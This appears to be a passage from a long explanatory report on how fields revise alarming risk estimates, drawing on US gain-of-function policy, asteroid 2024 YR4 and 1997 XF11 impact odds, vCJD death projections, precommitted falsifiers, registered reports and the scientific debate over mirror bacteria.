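Policymakers had to decide without an agreed number, and they changed which experiments their policies covered. The 2014 pause applied to three kinds of virus. The White House guidance of January 2017 applied to experiments likely to make any pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, but it exempted surveillance and vaccine production. In December 2017 the US health department adopted matching rules and resumed funding.

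Over the next seven years the department reviewed only four projects under these rules, which surprised people who had helped write them. In 63 of 361 responses to one survey, biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein concludes that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or the rules were missing most of the research. So nobody could be confident about the number of laboratories in Klotz's formula, let alone the risk at each.

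The estimates also came to measure different things. In 2012 Klotz put the chance of an escape within about five and a half years at 50%, a figure he now considers out of date. He later put the chance of a pandemic from laboratories like Fouchier's within five years at 2.37%. Because the two figures are for different events, the difference doesn't show that his estimate of the risk fell.

After COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, a city with a major coronavirus laboratory, the dispute became much more political. There is still no definitive evidence of whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and the NIH official Anthony Fauci denied it. Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant only work that the 2017 rules covered. Officials reviewed projects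 in private, so outsiders couldn't easily check how they applied those rules. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) asked the government to publish the reviews.

In May 2024 the White House issued rules that required special reviews for more studies, but they were narrower than an earlier proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times that Lipsitch gave the rules an A minus, marking them down for secrecy. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had worried about excessive restrictions, was also largely positive, so people who disagreed about the risk had come close to agreeing on how to manage it.

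That lasted until May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work and to replace the 2024 rules. Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines passed without a new policy, which disappointed critics of the research. The suspensions extended well beyond flu research. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), they stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

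The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on 28 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. If an experiment might have one of these outcomes, an independent board must first find that it falls outside the ban. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

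NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, welcomed the first explicit ban on research that he said could endanger American lives (*Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the definitions were broad and the penalties high. It also warned that the ban would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Its chief strategy officer would rather the government spent money on safer facilities and training (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

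Gronvall, who had praised the 2024 rules, thought the new policy was meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research generally. Lipsitch had spent a decade asking for tighter controls, but he said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive".

### Could new evidence relax the ban?

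The policy doesn't mention any estimate of the chance of an escape. Its key phrases, such as "substantial risk" and "non-trivial likelihood", have no numbers, and they mostly concern what an experiment might create. Better containment is therefore unlikely to make a banned experiment acceptable. Researchers must write a plan to reduce risks, but its purpose is to keep them from doing banned research. Someone could argue that a virus with almost no chance of escaping could not seriously harm society, but the policy doesn't specify how low the chance would have to be.

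The policy has some channels for evidence. The review board can clear individual projects that fall outside the ban, and it must publish a yearly report on its recommendations. Funding agencies must also report to the White House each year, and they can suggest better ways to assess risks and benefits. The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years. These reviews should consider "new risks" from advances in science and any problems in carrying out the policy, but the instructions don't include evidence that a known risk is smaller than people thought.

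Officials could still relax the ban at one of these reviews, since the policy allows them to update it as necessary. But no finding would oblige them to, and nobody has said in advance what finding would be enough. Researchers with good evidence of a lower risk would have to persuade officials both that the evidence was sound and that it justified relaxing the ban.

A separate proposal may produce better evidence. In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited views on a draft biosafety policy that would cover natural pathogens as well as genetically altered ones. According to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), institutions with NIH support would have to report confirmed or possible laboratory infections and any incident at the two highest levels of containment. To turn those reports into a rate, NIH would also need the number of hours worked in each kind of laboratory.

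## How do asteroid trackers and epidemiologists lower an estimate as data arrive?

Researchers arguing about laboratory escapes had only four infections to work with, but asteroid trackers can measure the same object night after night, and epidemiologists following an outbreak get a new case count every year. Asteroid trackers and epidemiologists have both publicly cut alarming estimates by a factor of a hundred or more, and outsiders could see which measurements led to the cuts.

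### Why an asteroid's odds rise before they fall

When astronomers discover an asteroid, they have seen only a short piece of its orbit. Small errors in its measured position grow when astronomers project the orbit years ahead, so they calculate a range of places where it could be on a given date. The chance of an impact is roughly the share of that range that Earth takes up.

Suppose an asteroid's possible positions form a line 1,000,000 km long that runs through Earth, and every position is equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so the chance of an impact is about 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 km and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.2%, although the asteroid's path has not changed. Once the line no longer reaches Earth, the chance falls to nearly zero.

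The line usually shrinks in small steps. Suppose each night's observations shorten it by a tenth. There is a 90% chance that Earth is on the part that remains, which raises the odds of impact from 1.27% to 1.41%, and a 10% chance that Earth is on the part ruled out, which lowers the odds to zero. Any one night will therefore most likely bring a small rise, even though the average of the possible results is still 1.27%, as the rule about expected estimates requires. Several rises in a row look ominous in the news, but at 3.2% the asteroid still has about a 97% chance of missing.

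### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and automated systems soon flagged a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The asteroid was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to severely damage a local region, according to the European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) calls it the most significant impact threat in almost two decades. The previous comparable case was Apophis, a much larger asteroid that in late 2004 briefly had an almost 3% chance of impact.

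The estimated odds that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth were 1.2% on 27 January 2025 and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, after a week when a bright Moon limited observations. They fell to 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after that, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). By 24 February they were 0.004%. While the odds were still rising, at 2.3%, NASA had said that they might keep rising, but that new data might also rule out an impact, as had happened with many other asteroids.

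The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of observers and modellers, had agreed beforehand to notify governments about any asteroid wider than about 10 metres with more than a 1% chance of impact. It had also agreed to issue a new notice if the odds later dropped below 1%. When that happened on 21 February, the network watched for three more days to confirm the drop and then announced it, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025). Because the rule was set before the warning was issued, nobody had to decide whether withdrawing the warning would be embarrassing.

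Three centres, one at NASA and two in Europe, calculated the odds of an impact. Their figures sometimes differed slightly, with ESA's peaking at 2.8% and NASA's at 3.1%. Such a small gap gave outsiders good reason to think that neither agency had made a serious mistake or deliberately skewed its answer.

As the odds of the asteroid hitting Earth fell, the odds of it hitting the Moon rose from 0.8% on 19 February to 1.7% on 24 February, because the shrinking range of possible positions still included the Moon. Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* reports that the odds of a lunar impact had reached 4.3% by the time the asteroid faded from view that spring. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, astronomers worked out that the James Webb Space Telescope might be able to detect it on two occasions in February 2026. Most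 people had assumed that nobody would see it again until 2028.

*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) reports that the asteroid will pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km. The updated orbit estimate also ruled out any Earth impact in the next hundred years, including one in 2047 that had been a remote possibility.

A single miss can't show whether 3.1% was the right estimate, because asteroids correctly given a 3.1% chance of impact still miss 97% of the time. The Webb observations are a better test of whether the astronomers were honest about their uncertainty. Before those observations, the astronomers had put one coordinate of the asteroid's 2032 path at 269,000 km, give or take 23,000 km. The new figure was about 280,600 km, give or take 720 km. The estimate had moved by only half the old margin of error, so that margin was not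 too narrow.

### The asteroid scare of 1998

Astronomers handled an earlier alarm much less well. In March 1998 Brian Marsden, of the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, might pass within 30,000 miles of Earth in 2028. He gave no probability of a collision. Time's *Asteroids* quotes him as saying that the chance was small "but not entirely out of the question".

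Other astronomers persuaded Marsden to release his latest data. Within hours, several of them had calculated that the chance of an impact was essentially zero, according to a critical account from the Southwest Research Institute (1998). Two astronomers asked him that evening to issue a correction, but he refused. At noon the next day, he was still telling reporters that the asteroid could hit.

Astronomers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) then found the asteroid in photographs from 1990, which pinned down its orbit. JPL's *Asteroid will miss Earth by comfortable distance in 2028* (1998) says that the lab's analysts had put the probability of an impact at zero before the photographs turned up. The alarm came from an incomplete analysis, and the existing data were enough to correct it.

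Marsden (1999), in *1997 XF11*, defended the announcement that the asteroid might hit Earth. His centre had published its predicted positions for 1990, and he argued that this was why others found the 1990 photographs so quickly. Chodas and Yeomans (1998), in *Could Asteroid 1997 XF11 Collide with Earth?*, confirm that the early orbits implied by far the closest approach anyone had predicted for an asteroid, so Marsden had good reason to ask for help. But he could have published the positions and data without telling reporters that a collision was possible.

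The rival centres also surprised each other. Marsden's colleague Dan Green learned of JPL's new prediction from reporters who had seen its press release. "It sounded like we didn't have our act together," he says in the National Association of Science Writers article *Asteroid Far-Miss Moves Astronomers to Rethink System*. NASA set up an office for near-Earth objects later that year, according to NDTV's *An asteroid was streaking towards Earth. A collision seemed all too possible*. The office, now called the Center for Near-Earth Object Studies, was one of the three centres that calculated the impact odds for 2024 YR4.

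### A scale that expects to be revised

In 1999 astronomers adopted the Torino scale, which rates an asteroid's hazard from 0 to 10 by its size and chance of impact. The scale described levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern". This wording caused trouble because the ratings of most asteroids at those levels soon fell to 0. A scientist quoted in Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* complained that the public saw NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw the prediction the next.

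In 2005 astronomers changed a description on the Torino scale, which rates asteroid impact hazards, to "meriting attention by astronomers". The scale's inventor, Richard Binzel, told MIT News that the wording had changed but the calculations had not. Softer wording can be used to play down a danger, so it mattered that Binzel said this openly and that anyone could check the levels.

According to The Planetary Society's *The Torino Scale*, the new text for level 1 also states that new observations "very likely will lead to re-assignment to Level 0". Readers who have seen this sentence have less reason to be surprised or suspicious when the level drops. An object still merits public attention under the scale if it has more than a 1% chance of a regionally damaging impact within a decade, as 2024 YR4 did when it reached level 3.

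NASA's automated Sentry page lists every known near-Earth asteroid with any chance of a future impact. When new data rule out an impact, Sentry moves the asteroid to a public table of dated removals, so readers can count how often this happens. One removed asteroid, 2025 FA22, reached a 1 in 8,300 chance of impact before astronomers ruled out an impact, according to *2024 YR4* (2026), a study of possible earlier sightings of the asteroid 2024 YR4.

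But the list covers only asteroids that astronomers have found. Even in 1998, the risk from undiscovered asteroids was far greater than the risk from 1997 XF11. Clearing one asteroid therefore gives almost no information about the total danger of an impact. ESA expects new telescopes to find more objects like 2024 YR4, so there may be more alarms even though the number of dangerous asteroids hasn't changed.

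### Predicting deaths from mad cow disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread through British cattle in the 1980s because farmers fed them the remains of other animals. On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught it, in a form called variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (vCJD). Doctors had identified only ten patients, all under 45, but about 750,000 infected cattle had already entered the food supply.

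Nobody knew how long variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease took to appear after infection, and *Bovine spongiform encephalopathy and variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease* (Brown, Will and colleagues, 2001) explains why this made the size of the outbreak hard to predict. The first patient fell ill in 1994. If the disease took 10 to 15 years to appear, the earliest patients had caught it in the early 1980s, when few cattle were infected, and the many people who ate infected beef later in the decade had yet to fall ill. If it took 5 to 10 years, the earliest patients had caught it when exposure was near its peak, and the outbreak would stay small. Depending on such assumptions, models predicted anything from fewer than a hundred cases to hundreds of thousands.

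A team at Imperial College London that included Azra Ghani, Christl Donnelly and Neil Ferguson used back-calculation, a method that epidemiologists had developed for AIDS. The number of people who fall ill in a given year depends on how many caught the disease in each earlier year and on what share of infections take that long to cause symptoms. If researchers know the number of cases and the usual delay, they can work backwards to the number of infections and then predict future cases.

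This worked well for cattle, because researchers had thousands of cases and a good idea of the delay between infection and symptoms. For people, they had few cases and didn't know the delay. Suppose 100 people have fallen ill so far. If half of all infected people would have symptoms by now, 200 people are infected and 100 cases are still to come. If only one in a thousand would, 100,000 are infected. Both explanations fit the 100 cases equally well.

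In *The transmission dynamics of BSE and vCJD* (2002), Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues describe about 15,000 scenarios that fitted the cases up to the end of 1999. The scenarios with the biggest outbreaks had long and variable delays. As each year's figures arrived, the team dropped scenarios that no longer fitted.

| Cases included up to the end of | Upper end of the team's projections |
|---|---|
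| 1997 | More than 1 million |
| 1999 | About 140,000 |
| 2000 | About 50,000 |
| 2001 | About 7,000 |
| 2002 | 540 |

The rows are not exactly comparable, because the first two give the largest total outbreak that fitted the data and the others give the top of a 95% range for future cases. The projections also covered only the 40% of the population with the same genetic type as every patient tested so far. But these differences are far too small to explain the fall.

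Very large outbreaks would have required cases to climb steeply. In 2000 there were 28 deaths, and researchers could show for the first time that the increase was more than chance. This worried people, but most of the scenarios had allowed for that many deaths. Deaths then fell to 20 in 2001 and 17 in 2002. The patients were also still young, which suggested that most older people were less susceptible or had less exposure.

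In April 2003 Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, in *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*, gave a best estimate of 40 future cases. They attributed the drop in the upper limit from 50,000 to 540 solely to the falling number of cases and the patients' stable ages. Better precautions could not explain the drop, because the model counted illness from beef that people had already eaten. The earlier upper limit had allowed for outbreaks that the new data ruled out.

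The same paper also included evidence for a higher estimate. Researchers had tested 8,318 surgically removed appendixes and found signs of the disease in one. When Ghani and colleagues added this result to the model, their best estimate rose from 40 to 100 and the upper limit from 540 to 2,600. They published both sets of figures, though omitting the appendix data would have made the paper more reassuring, and explained that the two kinds of data didn't fit together well.

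### How many people died

*Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the disease has killed 178 people in the UK, the last in 2016. About 174 of them caught it from food and had the usual genetic type. Since 121 people had died by the end of 2002, roughly 53 such deaths followed. That is somewhat more than the 2003 best estimate of 40, but well within its range of 9 to 540.

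Garske and Ghani (2010), in *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, gave a higher estimate. Their median forecast was 390 more cases, about ten times the 2003 figure, largely because they also considered blood transfusions and people with other genetic types, who might take much longer to fall ill. So far, a second wave of cases hasn't occurred.

Roberts and colleagues now estimate a 48% chance of no further UK cases and forecast an average of 2.7 more cases. Their own checks suggest that the forecast may be a little low. When they fitted the model only to cases up to 2006, it predicted about 7 cases for 2007 to 2023, but there were 18. A version that allowed for more very long delays predicted 6.6 future cases. They also considered a pessimistic scenario with 65 more cases, but it implied 5 or 6 between 2024 and 2026, and doctors had found none by September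 2025.

A lack of cases is weaker evidence than it used to be, because only an examination of the brain can confirm the disease and doctors now perform far fewer autopsies. They performed them in 70% to 80% of suspected cases of any form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease twenty years ago, but in fewer than 10% now. Roberts and colleagues therefore want more autopsies, even though they think officials could consider dropping some costly precautions, such as using disposable instruments to remove tonsils. They would keep the filtering of white cells from donated blood.

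### The earlier promise that beef was safe

The public had good reason to distrust official statements about BSE. The Irish Times' *Avoiding a health scare led on to a national tragedy* recalls that in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to show his confidence in British beef by feeding a burger to his four-year-old daughter. Officials assumed that BSE would behave like scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that doesn't infect people. That assumption became less certain when domestic cats and zoo animals began to catch BSE.

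The BSE Inquiry determined in its *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) that the government had not lied about BSE. Officials sincerely believed that the risk to people was remote, and they were preoccupied with preventing an overreaction. The inquiry still called their campaign of reassurance a mistake. When the government announced the link to human disease in 1996, people felt betrayed and lost confidence in what it said about risk.

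Officials had not hidden the new scientific findings, but they never told the public that those findings made human infection seem more likely. Some also said that beef was safe without adding that this depended on precautions, such as keeping cattle brains and spinal cords out of food. The BSE Inquiry found that these statements gave the impression that people couldn't catch BSE. Many of those responsible for the precautions believed this and were less rigorous as a result, so the reassurance may have added to the danger.

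Ingham (2003), reporting for Agence France-Presse, recalled the alarm in 2000 when the epidemiologists admitted that the final toll could be anywhere from a few score to 136,000. The eventual toll was within that range, so they could lower the upper limit without taking back anything they had said. The ministers could not revise their statements in this way, because a single confirmed human case would contradict them.

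### What other fields can copy

Asteroid trackers and the vCJD modellers had published their methods before the decisive data arrived, so they couldn't easily choose a method that gave the answer they wanted. New data came often, and they routinely revised their estimates. They could explain a change by pointing to a night's telescope observations or a year's vCJD deaths.

The astronomers also had a model that everyone trusted. Gravity almost entirely determines where 2024 YR4 will be in 2032. Allowing for the slight push an asteroid gets from giving off heat added only 5% to the uncertainty in the Webb team's forecast. The vCJD modellers, by contrast, had to estimate the delay between infection and symptoms from the same cases they were trying to predict, which is why their range was so wide for so long.

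Dangers that produce no partial results are much harder to track. Suppose one model of an outbreak predicts 20 deaths next year and another predicts 40. If 17 people die, and deaths vary randomly around the prediction, the result favours the lower forecast by about 3,700 to one. Now suppose one person gives a danger a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe each year and another gives it 0.1%. A year without a catastrophe favours the lower figure by only 1.009 to one.

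Researchers who study engineered pandemics or AI can still publish their methods, let rivals check the calculations and set regular dates for revising their estimates. But on most of those dates the new evidence will be indirect, such as a count of laboratory accidents or a test of what an AI system can do. Someone will have to judge how much it should change the estimated chance of a catastrophe, and people who disagree about the danger will probably disagree about that too.

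## Can a field say in advance what would lower its estimate?

People can argue for years about what indirect evidence about a danger means, and by then they usually know which answer suits them. A field can avoid some of this by deciding what a result would mean before anyone has seen it. It can do so with a precommitted falsifier, which is an observation named in advance, with a threshold and a date, that would lower or raise a risk estimate by a stated amount.

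### What to write down

Suppose some ecologists think there is a 10% chance that an engineered soil microbe would spread uncontrollably if it escaped. They say they would be reassured if it "did badly in realistic tests". Someone puts the microbe in tanks of soil, and after three months 2% of the cells are still alive. The company that makes the microbe points out that 98% died. The ecologists reply that the survivors are enough to start a new population. Both descriptions are accurate, and each side can say the result supports its view because nobody said before the test how many survivors would be too many.

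| What the ecologists must settle | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The microbe does badly | Share of cells alive in 20 sealed tanks of natural soil |
| Threshold | Few survive | Below 1 in 1,000 after 90 days, in at least 19 tanks |
| Date | When the research is ready | Results by 30 June 2028 |
| Judge | The scientific community | Two laboratories, one chosen by each side |
| Change in the estimate | We would be reassured | From 10% to about 1% after a pass, and to about 83% after a fail |
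| Practical consequence | Rules could be relaxed | Greenhouse trials may begin, but outdoor trials stay banned |

Without a date, the ecologists can always say that the important tests are still to come. Naming the practical consequence in advance makes it harder for anyone to claim afterwards that a lower estimate justifies dropping every precaution. AI companies do something similar when they tie extra safeguards to a threshold of dangerous capability. The asteroid network's rule for withdrawing a warning had nearly all of these parts, but astronomers had the advantage of already agreeing on how to calculate the odds.

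### Weak tests and strong tests

To fill in the row about the estimate, the ecologists have to ask how often the microbe would pass the test if it were dangerous, and how often if it were harmless. At an estimate of 10%, the danger would be real in 100 of 1,000 cases like theirs and absent in the other 900.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 microbes are dangerous, and a weak test passes 70% of the dangerous ones and 98% of the harmless ones. Then 70 dangerous microbes and 882 harmless ones pass, so a pass lowers the estimated chance that a microbe is dangerous only from 10% to about 7.4%. If the test passed just 10% of the dangerous microbes, 10 dangerous and 882 harmless ones would pass, and a pass would lower the estimate to about 1.1%.

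| Test | Passes if the danger is real | Passes if it is not | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 98% | 7.4% | 62.5% |
| Strong | 10% | 98% | 1.1% | 83.3% |

A harmless microbe is equally likely to pass a weak test or a strong one. Passing the strong test is more reassuring only because a dangerous microbe would probably fail it. Anyone who reports good news from a test should therefore be able to say how likely the same result would have been if the danger were real.

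The last column is necessary because the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 10%, and the strong test has a 10.8% chance of a fail. Suppose the company's scientists also start at 10% and would drop to 1.1% after a pass, but would blame a fail on contamination and stay at 10%. Their later estimates would average about 2%, so they don't really believe 10% now. The ecologists would make the opposite mistake if they raised their estimate after a fail but dismissed every pass.

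The agreement also has to limit the number of attempts. If the company can run the strong test three times and report only the best result, a dangerous microbe has about a 27% chance of passing at least once, assuming the runs are independent. A reported pass then lowers the estimate only to about 2.9%.

People may disagree about the pass rates. If the ecologists think a dangerous microbe would pass the test 70% of the time and the company thinks 10%, a single pass will leave the ecologists' estimate of the danger at 7.4% and the company's at 1.1%, even though both started with the same estimate. If they discover the disagreement before running the test, they can still redesign it.

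### How a field protects its main claim

The philosopher Imre Lakatos explained in 1970 why scientists so rarely accept that a result has refuted them. In his account, a research programme has a "hard core" of claims that its members won't give up, and a "protective belt" of side assumptions that they will change when a prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it.

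Changing a side assumption is therefore not a sign of bad faith. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its adjustments led to new predictions that turned out to be true, and degenerating if they only explained away failures. At the time, though, the astronomers looking for Vulcan were adjusting a side assumption in the same way as the ones who found Neptune.

Researchers who believe that a technology could cause a catastrophe can adjust many side assumptions after a reassuring test. They can say that the tank was too small, or that the next version of the microbe will be hardier. People who believe the technology is safe can say after an alarming test that the dose was unrealistic. Any of these objections might be right. Writing a falsifier forces both sides to raise their objections before the test, when they can still improve the test or agree that it is weak. If someone raises a new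 objection afterwards, outsiders can see that it wasn't raised before the test.

### Publishing whatever happens

Psychology offers some evidence that advance commitment changes what people report. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan for a study before the researchers collect data, and agrees to publish the results however they turn out. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

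Some of this gap may have other causes. Researchers chose which format to use, and they may have preferred registered reports for hypotheses they already doubted. More than half of the registered reports also repeated earlier studies, which researchers often do because they are suspicious of the original. But even among the 30 that tested something new, only 50% supported their hypothesis. Psychologists are unlikely to guess right 96% of the time, so much of the gap probably comes from unpublished studies and from analyses that researchers adjusted until the results supported the hypothesis.

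Selective publication could bias a field's estimate of a danger in either direction. Suppose 50 laboratories run the tank test on harmless microbes. About one will get a fail by chance, and if journals print only alarming results, people will read only about that one. If companies pay for the tests and release only the passes, readers will be falsely reassured. A field that says in advance what result would lower its estimate therefore needs to set a threshold and guarantee that the results will be published.

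### The warning about mirror bacteria

Biologists recently warned about mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made, and attached a condition to the warning. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. With suitable food, it would work as well as its natural counterpart, but its molecules would fit badly with those of every other living thing.

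In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that this mismatch could make mirror bacteria extremely dangerous. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to eat them. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not recognise mirror bacteria. Bacteria often slip through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the body normally clears them. If it couldn't clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial share of plant and animal species, including humans, but thought the ability to build a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away.

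The warning went against some of the signers' interests. Most had begun as sceptics, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria. Kate Adamala had worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. However, according to a summary of the accompanying *Technical report on mirror bacteria*, Open Philanthropy helped support the work. Open Philanthropy also supports the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that eleven of the signers advise.

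Adamala and colleagues wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". They did not define "compelling", set a date, or say who would judge the evidence. They also gave no probability, so there was no number to lower. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, participants at the 2025 Asilomar anniversary meeting adopted a similar condition, "unless future research convincingly demonstrates" safety. That condition has the same gaps.

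In 2024, scientists had so little data on mirror life that it would have been hard to say in advance how far a given result should change their estimate of the risk. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a poll at a meeting of 125 people, including biosafety officers, life scientists and congressional staff. Asked how risky it would be to create mirror life, 36% answered "don't know", 27% "moderately risky" and 34% "very" or "extremely" risky. The group couldn't have agreed on how far a result should change its estimate, because more than a third of those who answered didn't have one.

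### What could count as compelling evidence

Mirror bacteria can spread only if they find enough food. Scientists can test this without making the bacteria, because reflecting an organism along with everything around it doesn't change how it grows. An ordinary bacterium living on mirror-image food should therefore grow as well as a mirror bacterium living on ordinary food.

A sceptical speaker presented the results of such a test at a workshop in September 2025, and the National Academies published the slides. The soil bacterium *Acinetobacter baylyi* grew far worse on mirror-image glucose and amino acids than on the normal forms. The speaker called this species an extreme case but thought that mirror bacteria would generally have a huge disadvantage in the wild.

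Adamala and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt this. Many bacteria, including *E. coli*, grow well on simple nutrients that have no handedness, and scientists might engineer a mirror bacterium to digest ordinary glucose. This reply changes a side assumption to protect the main claim, but the group had published it before the workshop. It also leads to a new prediction that scientists can test safely by engineering ordinary bacteria to digest mirror glucose and measuring how well they compete. A fair falsifier would specify the hardiest strain that someone could plausibly make, because the failure of a weak one would show little.

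The evidence on immunity is mixed. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* describes a vaccine based on the outer coat of the anthrax bacterium, which naturally contains mirror-image amino acids. The vaccine produced antibodies that helped immune cells engulf the bacteria, so the immune system can respond to such molecules. But it probably couldn't produce the responses that depend on T cells, because the body can't cut mirror proteins into the pieces that T cells recognise. Some other defences don't depend on handedness. *Microbial Primer*, a 2026 introduction to the subject, accepts that these might still work but says it is unclear what would activate them.

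Not every indirect test has been reassuring. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets*, another 2026 paper, found that, in computer models, existing antibiotics bound less well to the mirror versions of their targets. This suggests that doctors would have fewer ways to treat an infection.

Speakers at the workshop came close to proposing falsifiers. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), participants suggested testing agreed mirror components in animals or in organoids (small lab-grown versions of organs). They wanted to know how quickly an immune system would respond and what would happen after repeated exposure. James Wagstaff called for a research agenda to narrow the gap between experts' assessments of the risk. To turn these questions into falsifiers, the two sides would still have to agree on how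 strong an immune response must be to count as protection.

### One set of equations, two conclusions

In 2026 Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues, in *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, modelled whether a few mirror bacteria could establish themselves in an ecosystem full of ordinary ones. The mirror bacteria found little suitable food, because ordinary organisms produce and recycle molecules of the opposite handedness. The team concluded that competition and poor nutrition would severely limit mirror life across a broad range of conditions.

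In one of the team's simpler models, mirror bacteria spread if their feeding rate divided by their death rate is higher than the same ratio for ordinary bacteria. If they feed half as fast, they can spread only if they die less than half as fast. Suppose they do feed half as fast, but escape all the predators, viruses and hostile microbes that kill ordinary bacteria. If those enemies cause 70% of ordinary bacteria's deaths, the mirror bacteria's death rate is 30% of the ordinary rate, and they spread. If those enemies cause only 40%, the mirror bacteria's death rate is 60% of the ordinary rate, and they die out.

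Six scientists, five of whom had signed the 2024 warning, replied in July in *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026). They objected that many of the main models gave mirror and ordinary bacteria the same death rate, which left out the advantage that had caused the alarm. When the models included predators that attacked only ordinary bacteria, mirror bacteria could invade. Pla-Mauri and colleagues had said this result applied mainly to damaged ecosystems or unusually strong predation. Agashe and colleagues answered that heavy losses to predators, viruses and immune systems are normal in surface waters, fertile soil and animal bodies.

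Both groups accept that the outcome depends on whether mirror bacteria's lower mortality outweighs their poorer feeding, yet one group found the models reassuring and the other found them worrying. They could have agreed beforehand to measure feeding rates and causes of death in ten named environments, and to state what each group would believe if poorer feeding outweighed lower mortality in nine of them. Even that result would apply mostly to small escapes. In the supplement to their paper, Pla-Mauri and colleagues found that a large release could survive without any advantage in death rate, because it brings a supply of mirror nutrients with it.

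A result about fully mirrored bacteria also wouldn't establish how dangerous hybrids are. *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes* argues that fully mirrored microbes lack the metabolism to be a lasting threat, but that microbes combining mirrored and ordinary molecules could be worse. Someone persuaded by this paper should lower their estimate of the risk from fully mirrored microbes and raise their estimate of the risk from hybrids.

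### A checkpoint for a different question

Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, objects to restricting research because of such a distant danger. Zhu (2025) points out that the laboratory needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. A mirror bacterium would need hundreds to thousands of different components, correctly folded and assembled. Zhu also suspects that a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror proteins, because some of the sugar chains in living cells are less uniform in handedness.

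Zhu proposes using as a checkpoint the first assembly of a self-replicating cell of ordinary handedness from biological parts. Making a mirror version would be much harder, so Zhu thinks governments would still have time to act. The checkpoint is easier to recognise than "compelling evidence", but it measures how close scientists are to making mirror bacteria, not how dangerous the bacteria would be. If nobody reaches it by 2040, the estimated chance of a disaster before 2050 should fall, but a mirror bacterium made in 2060 would be just as harmful as one made earlier.

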